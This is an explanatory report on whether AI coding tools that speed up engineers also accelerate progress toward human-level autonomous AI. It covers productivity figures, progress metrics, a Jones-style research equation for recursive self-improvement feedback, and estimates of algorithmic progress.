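# Do faster AI tools mean faster progress toward human-level autonomous AI?

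## What does it mean for AI progress to go faster?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Most of these tools are coding agents, programs built on a language model that write code, run it, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Engineers who use them report working several times faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own staff in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers probably overstate the gain.

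Many people are quick to conclude from reports like these that if the people who build AI work four times faster, AI must be improving faster. They also conclude that a machine that can do everything a skilled human mind can do must be that much nearer.

Faster AI tools may well speed up AI progress, but the gain in progress need not match the gain in productivity. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. But Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up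 its own development?*

### From a faster engineer to an earlier date

The everyday inference needs three links to hold.

1. Task uplift has to raise research effort. Task uplift, or "leverage" in ordinary speech, is the factor by which AI tools speed up one person's work or raise its value. Research effort is the combined input to AI research: human labour, AI labour and the computing power that researchers use for experiments.
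2. Research effort has to raise the rate at which models improve. The progress multiplier expresses the result: how many times faster models improve than they did in some stated earlier period.
3. The faster rate has to bring forward the date at which human-level AI arrives.

Any of these links can shrink or enlarge the effect. An engineer who writes code four times faster may spend the saved hours waiting for an experiment to finish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave Anthropic's staff polls very little weight, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as a company's gain and partly because people answered with little effort. Task uplift can also understate what a company gains. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person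 four years. Nobody would have done that work by hand, so the company gained the fixes even though no one's time was saved.

AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which slows progress, but better models also make better research assistants, which speeds it up. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks the slowing effect is large. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she roughly estimates that researchers' labour has to go four to nine times faster to double the overall pace of progress.

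The arrival date also depends on how much progress remains. Doubling the rate saves five years if the remaining progress would have taken ten years at the old rate, but only one year if it would have taken two. If the rate keeps rising, the date comes sooner still, provided that what is improving is what human-level AI requires.

### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, using an enormous amount of data, to improve the outputs. This takes a huge number of calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Researchers call computing power in general "compute".

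Most of the work comes before the training run that produces the finished model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into having and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, a researcher might suspect that filtering the data differently would help. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. Most ideas fail, or help small models but not large ones. The ideas that work are used in the final training run, which can occupy a huge number of chips for months. The company then usually trains the model further on tasks with feedback, tests it and releases it. After that, people run the model without changing its weights.

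Three uses of compute follow from this, and the differences between them matter a good deal later on:

- Training compute goes into training the model itself.
- Experimental compute goes into trial runs and tests that never become a released product. It is easy to underrate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.
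- Inference compute runs a model that is already trained. A customer's question uses it, and so does an AI research assistant working inside the company.

Building a better model takes compute, data, and algorithms. The data includes text, worked examples, and practice problems with answers that a program can check. Algorithms are the methods a company uses to turn data and compute into a capable model, such as the network's internal design or the order of training. AI tools help mainly by finding better algorithms and preparing better data. They cannot produce more chips, but they can help a company get more use out of the chips it has.

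AI tools also help with some parts of AI development more than others. Favaro and Clark divide the work into engineering (writing code and keeping systems running) and research (deciding what to try and what the results mean). They say Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than them at choosing which goals to pursue.

### What the yardsticks measure

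Saying that models are improving twice as fast requires a scale for measuring improvement. Three scales are in common use, and none is fully satisfactory.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 on one simple benchmark, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Researchers multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, a rough measure of how much training a model has had, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

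Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement left over after they account for added compute, so their estimates include any errors in the compute figures and may include gains from better data. Efficiency gains also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found yearly gains of about 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier. A saving on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. These estimates also usually compare models at a fixed level of skill at predicting text, which doesn't directly measure how well a model can manage a project.

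The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what finished models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score. This helps with comparing models over time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master each new benchmark almost as soon as it appears, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones.

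An index point has no natural meaning, so comparisons help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Across models, Cunningham and colleagues find a slope that works out to about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute. The index omits everything its benchmarks omit, which is a lot. METR says that Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the source of the 1.9 figure, covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the real improvement. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks of AI research concentrate on software engineering and mostly don't test the choice of ideas. They also doubt that higher scores translate directly into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting a tool into real work.

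METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours instead of points. METR used three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can spend a full eight hours. It graded each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then estimated each model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

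A horizon of five hours does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that anyone could safely hand it a five-hour job. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The headline number leaves out reliability, as well as work that no one can score cleanly. The test also has too few long tasks to measure very long horizons, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, managed at least 16 hours. Second Thoughts objects in particular to using the trend line to predict when human-level AI will arrive, since the tasks were never a sample of everything people do at work.

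### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Suppose the best models go from gaining 15 index points a year to gaining 30, and stay at that rate. Progress is faster, with a constant progress multiplier of 2.

Suppose instead that they gain 15 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 27 in the third. Progress is accelerating, because the yearly gain rises by about a third each year. After three years, the accelerating path has gained 62 points, compared with 90 for the steady path of 30 points a year, so accelerating progress is not necessarily ahead at any particular moment. If the pattern held, the yearly gain would pass 30 in the fourth year, and the total would overtake the steady path's total in the sixth. A forecaster who mistook one path for the other would match the early data tolerably well but be badly wrong in the long run.

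The field usually counts progress as steady when the doubling time stays the same. A time horizon that doubles every seven months fits this definition, even though it grows by minutes at first and by hours later, which looks like acceleration on a chart with a linear scale. A constant yearly gain in ECI points also counts as steady, because it corresponds to effective compute multiplying by a constant factor each year. By this convention, progress accelerates when the doubling time shortens, as in the change from seven months to about four that Anthropic reports.

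METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate of progress over one period with the average over an earlier one. It is evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't by itself show whether the rate is still rising. Even a constant higher rate is hard to sustain, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra argues that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, unless compute or staff grow faster than before.

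The cause of an acceleration also matters. A company could go from 15 points to 20 to 27 by buying chips at an ever faster rate, but the climb would end when the money ran out. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only when AI systems can keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. The models of feedback can be used to calculate how strong the feedback must be for that to happen.

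### Which finish line?

"Human-level autonomous AI" here means AI that can do the full range of skilled mental work, over long periods, without human direction. Forecasters use different tests for whether AI has reached that level. One requires AI to be better than a top professional at all non-physical work. Another, which Clark has used, requires only that an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved.

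A system that meets the demanding definition would more or less meet the other one too, since AI research is itself non-physical work, but the reverse isn't true. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, useful across the economy, and they think rapid gains are more likely to come first in the narrow kind. A company might have a system that designs and trains better models, work whose results can be tested quickly, but that still handles a delicate negotiation or a hospital's five-year plan worse than an experienced person does. If the missing skills depend on data that is slow to collect, the two milestones could be years apart. The gap could be short if that system finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which they also consider possible.

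Even "able to build its own successor" covers a wide range of capabilities. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes three milestones from an earlier essay by Cotra. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a field going without any humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed the field up. An AI system at adequacy could build a successor but take much longer than today's mixed teams of people and machines, so the milestone could be reached with little change in the pace of progress.

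### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

AI that improves AI is often called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people who use the term agree on very little else about its meaning. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers apply it to any feedback from models to their successors, others require feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and others require full autonomy. Favaro and Clark use the term in this last sense. Yet in his newsletter in June 2026, Clark offered both a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions.

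The confusion weakens the argument because it suggests that full automation is the decisive moment. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not, if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if compute runs short. Acceleration can also come well before full automation. METR (2026) criticised a February risk report from Anthropic for overlooking how much AI research might speed up while people were still doing part of it.

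AI progress can therefore speed up without full automation, and even full automation may not lead to an intelligence explosion. It is more useful to ask whether better models speed up work on their successors slightly, substantially, or enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. The rest of this report uses these descriptions instead of "recursive self-improvement."

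## How could better tools make AI progress accelerate?

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion rests on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people have since questioned Good's certainty.

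Good's argument depends on how much better each machine is than the last, which he didn't specify. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better successor, but none is ever as much as 22 per cent better than the first.

### Engelbart's tools for building tools

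Good imagined a machine more intelligent than any human, but a milder version of his argument requires only tools that help people build better tools, which is closer to what coding agents do now. The economist Robin Hanson raised this version in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself, uses each generation to build the next, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor to believe the plan.

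The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers as a rapidly improving set of tools. He called this "bootstrapping", or continually improving the improvement process, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had them. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

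Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the loop itself was too weak, because a mouse helps people work faster but doesn't help them much to invent the next such tool.

Coding agents do better than the mouse on Yudkowsky's test, because AI companies use them directly to build their successors. This shows that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compares the loop to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below one, and grows until something stops it if k is above one.

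How quickly progress accelerates also depends on how long each trip round the loop takes. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a small fraction of the neutrons had not come out late, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. A better training method can go into use much sooner than a new chip factory, so feedback through software could be far faster than equally strong feedback through hardware.

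### Why better chips didn't design ever better chips

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. Drug research shows a similar pattern. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s.

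Computer chips are the most useful precedent, because engineers have for decades designed them with software that runs on earlier chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses this example. If this feedback loop were enough to make progress accelerate, chip progress should have become easier to sustain.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because research effort grew about 18-fold. Better design tools presumably helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem.

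Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is working on the problem. This seems right, but it isn't enough to show that AI progress would slow down, since the number of researchers could grow faster than discoveries get harder to make. Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Chips got better, but the engineers designing them stayed much the same. If AI systems do the research, improving AI also improves the researchers and increases their number.

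### An equation for research

Economists have a simple model for weighing these two forces. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising. R is research effort. The Greek letters are fixed numbers that describe what kind of problem AI research is:

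- λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort turns into extra progress. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery. If it is 0.5, doubling effort raises the speed only 1.4 times, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always gives the same percentage improvement. If it is 1, the same effort gives half the percentage improvement once A has doubled.

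Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. A larger A lowers this rate, so research effort has to keep growing just to hold it steady, as it did with chips.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In steady growth, A grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly assume for recent years, then λ equals β and the return is 1.

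### One boost or a growing boost

Now suppose a new AI tool doubles research effort overnight. Effort then goes on tripling every year as before, but from twice the level.

Progress speeds up immediately, but the company also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. By then, algorithmic efficiency is about twice what it would otherwise have been, and it stays twice as high. At the old rate of tripling every year, a doubling takes about 7.6 months, so the company stays about 7.6 months ahead of its old schedule.

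Cotra argues that growth stays faster only if the boost itself keeps growing. If AI doubles research effort this year, quadruples it next year and multiplies it by eight the year after, total effort grows sixfold a year instead of threefold. The growth of algorithmic efficiency then rises to sixfold a year as well. The table shows both boosts, with λ, β and the starting level of A all set to 1.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
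|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Effort doubles once | 1 | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| Boost doubles every year, building up gradually | 1 | 4.1 | 22 | 133 |

After the first year, the company with the single boost is ahead. Its algorithmic efficiency has grown fivefold instead of threefold, so its progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before. By the third year, that multiplier has fallen to 1.04. Measuring progress soon after a company adopts a good tool can therefore show a large speedup that is already fading.

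The growing boost also speeds up progress only modestly. Raising growth from threefold a year to sixfold cuts the doubling time from 7.6 months to 4.6, which makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. To sustain that pace, AI must multiply research effort by 32 after five years and by about 1,000 after ten. Progress still doesn't keep accelerating, because growth settles at sixfold a year.

A boost could still grow for a long time without any feedback, because companies keep adding chips to run AI workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument about research in every field. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. AI labour adds little to total research effort while it is a tiny part of it, but the total grows much faster once AI labour rivals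 human labour.

### A boost that feeds itself

In these examples the boost came from outside the equation. The loop closes when algorithmic efficiency itself produces research effort.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so assume that doubling A also doubles R. (A measures the efficiency of training a model rather than running one, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats the two as improving at about the same pace.) Assume too that β is 1, so the return to research is λ.

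Each doubling of A requires twice the increase of the last, since going from 1 to 2 adds 1 and going from 2 to 4 adds 2. Research effort has also doubled, which multiplies the speed of discovery by 2^λ. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^λ times as long as the last, which is 1.23 times as long if the return λ is 0.7 and 0.81 times as long if it is 1.3.

If the first doubling takes four months, the three paths look like this:

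| Return to research | First five doublings, in months | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 4.9, 6.1, 7.5, 9.2 | About 10 years |
| 1.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.3 | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 | About 19 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. The difference between taking ten years and taking 19 months comes entirely from the return to research. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first, because an outside observer would have to distinguish a second doubling of 3.2 months from one of 4.9 months using uncertain measurements of algorithmic efficiency.

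With a return of 1.3, the doubling times shrink so fast that even an infinite number of them add up to only about 21 months. Economists call this growth that reaches infinity in finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must fail before then. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model of world population that fit past growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. The accelerating pattern may still describe several doublings well, which would be enough to matter.

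### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The assumption that doubling A doubles research effort is convenient but too simple, so the general condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. AI progress accelerates by itself if a one per cent rise in A increases the speed of discovery, dA/dt, by more than one per cent, with human researchers and computing power held fixed. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so it rises only if dA/dt grows by a larger percentage than A.

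Cunningham and colleagues get this total elasticity by adding up the effects of A on its own growth. In the Jones equation there are two:

(1 − β) + λ × (elasticity of research effort to A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of what researchers have already found, including the growing difficulty of finding more. The second is the feedback through AI. Growth accelerates only if the two terms add up to more than one. If they add up to exactly one, growth is steady, and if they add up to less, growth slows until something outside the loop drives it.

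The feedback also works only if better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces discoveries. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of these steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. If the return to research is 1.3 but a one per cent improvement in algorithms adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, because people still do much of the work, the product is 0.65. That is below 1, so the loop helps but isn't strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

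The same arithmetic explains why chip progress stayed steady despite a high return to research. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which implies a return of roughly 5. With a return that high, progress would have accelerated sharply if every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the research workforce. But better chips only gave human engineers better tools, so the industry had to hire more engineers and spend more money to keep progress steady. Chips are therefore good evidence that useful tools alone need not cause acceleration, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the tools could do the research themselves.

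### Why full automation isn't enough

Full automation removes the need for human researchers, so it can greatly strengthen the link from better algorithms to more research effort, but it doesn't make ideas easier to find. If the return to research is 0.7, a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips still follows the slowing path in the table.

That laboratory could still make very fast progress at first, even if the progress wasn't self-sustaining. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose automation multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, with no further feedback, under the same assumptions as the example of a single doubling. Algorithmic efficiency would rise about 200-fold in the first year, nearly five years' progress at the old rate. It would rise about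 fourfold in the second year, and annual growth would then gradually fall back towards tripling. A hundred times as many researchers would probably mean much less than a hundred times the research effort, because experiments need computing power too.

A loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration can still raise the steady rate of progress. The path with a return of 0.7 slows down only because nothing else in the example grows. If companies keep adding chips, each gain from the new chips improves algorithms, which adds research effort, which improves algorithms a little more. The extra gains shrink at each step, and the total is a fixed multiple of the original gain. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives the multiple as 1/(1 − r), where r measures the strength of the loop. An r of 0.5 doubles the rate of progress, and an r of 0.7 multiplies it by about 3.3.

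Using his own quick guesses for several inputs, including how fast AI researchers would improve as chips accumulate, Davidson also estimated that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast after full automation. He assumed that half of AI progress comes from software and half from additional computing power. Only the software half speeds up, so total progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

### What the equation leaves out

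The Jones model represents all research effort as a single number, R, so quantity can make up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the usual version of the model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems unlikely, however many students there are.

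The paper's alternative model separates two ways in which AI can improve. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, as if the population of AI researchers had grown. Greater capability increases the share of tasks that AI can perform. While some tasks are still beyond AI, making it more efficient may not help with those tasks. The example with a fixed stock of chips left out this problem because I assumed that AI could do every task.

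The numbers λ and β may not stay fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI helps more with some parts of model-building than others. For example, if the code that runs on each chip already gets half of the chip's theoretical performance, it can improve only twofold, however many AI researchers work on it. So progress might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a year and then stop meeting it.

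Thorstad makes a similar point about the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Strong feedback at one moment is weak evidence that it will last through many generations of AI.

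### The slower loop through money

Better models also attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips, data and researchers needed to make models better still. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback clearly happens already at individual AI companies, although investors still provide most of the money.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the technological ones. In its model, research in one field raises productivity in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if all the loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so no single loop has to be strong enough alone. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up. A software loop of 0.7 would fall short by itself, but another 0.4 from investment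 would bring the total to 1.1, which is enough.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The six-year figure deserves little weight because it comes from a simple model with the same unrealistic ending as the 21-month example. The more useful result is that a little automation elsewhere can make up for weak feedback in software. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic research on advanced AI, conclude more cautiously that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one unless machines also took over production.

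Money takes longer to speed up AI progress than a better algorithm does. A company has to raise it, order the chips, and find a site and enough electricity for a data centre. Local opposition can also stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that depends on this loop isn't self-sustaining in the sense used here, and it would falter if investors lost patience or construction fell behind.

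## What do the records of computing power and algorithms show?

The earlier example, in which the return to research was 1, assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Published estimates of the growth in efficiency range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. If effort triples while efficiency doubles, the return is about 0.6, and progress at a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow. If efficiency instead rises tenfold, the return is about 2.1, and progress at the same laboratory would accelerate sharply. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the historical record, which is fairly good for chips and poor for algorithms.

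### Growth in computing power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold about every 18 months. The total stock of AI chips, which is also needed for experiments and for answering customers' questions, grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

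Training compute can outgrow the chip stock for a while. At these rates, training compute grows about 90-fold over three years and the chip stock about 36-fold. Companies can make up the difference by giving one run a larger share of the chips, running it for longer or getting more computation out of each chip. They can't do this indefinitely, so growth in training compute must eventually slow to match growth in the chip stock, unless the stock starts growing faster.

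The newest figures show no sign that the supply of computing power is growing faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also accounts for chip memory and the connections between chips. Spending is still growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

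Finding out how much compute went into a particular model is much harder. Most leading models are closed (their makers don't release the weights), and Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. Data are scarcest for post-training, in which a model that has already learned to predict huge amounts of text, through pre-training, is trained further on tasks with feedback. Outsiders also can't safely assume that the old trend continued. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

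### Algorithms as the unexplained remainder

Estimates of algorithmic progress attribute to algorithms any gains that compute doesn't explain, so poor data on compute can badly distort the estimates. If a company's training compute grew fivefold but outsiders believe it grew 2.5-fold, they will attribute a factor of two to better algorithms when it came from additional compute.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it. This easily goes wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year. Anson Ho uses this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver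 of AI progress* (February 2026) to show how unreliable such trend lines are.

An earlier study that Ho helped lead used a statistical model instead. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with enough information to use. They started from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

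loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of text used to train it. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A larger N or D lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real N and D stay the same. This extra growth is their measure of algorithmic progress. For example, suppose a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2018 model with twice the weights and twice the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so two years of better methods have cut the compute needed for that performance by a factor of four.

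"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, usually rounded to three. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. More compute therefore contributed more than better algorithms. By a separate calculation, scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement.

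Ho and colleagues warned that their data do not directly show a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000. Better methods and bigger models also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have since made other estimates using different methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill and colleagues derived one from a model of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI published an estimate based on benchmark scores in December 2025, and Ho's February 2026 article gives his best guess for all training, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how little compute newer models need to match older ones. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used results from a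 public contest in which entrants train a small model as quickly as possible.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range (80 or 95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | Not given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
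| MIRI, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

One reason for the spread is that matching existing models is easier than surpassing them. To match an existing model, a company can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the original. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself improve the best models, which would be necessary for human-level AI to arrive earlier.

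The estimates also combine better algorithms with better data. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain a gain that large, and thinks most of it may come from data. Companies now filter their training text heavily, use models to write some of it, and tailor it to the tasks they want models to do well. Better data still counts as progress in the feedback loop, but it may raise benchmark scores more than general ability.

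Many of the statistical estimates also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimates much too high or much too low. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate in one of his own papers.

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at three or four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them: the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues; a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and an estimate of about three that adjusts for falling hardware prices. The first is about the compute needed to train a model, while the last is about prices, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

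### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which is almost 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

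Much of the missing gain appeared in larger models. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, improves faster with more compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the gap keeps widening in the same way, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of notable 2023 models.

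A second improvement whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A 2020 rule favoured models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, makes little difference to small models but reduces the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7.

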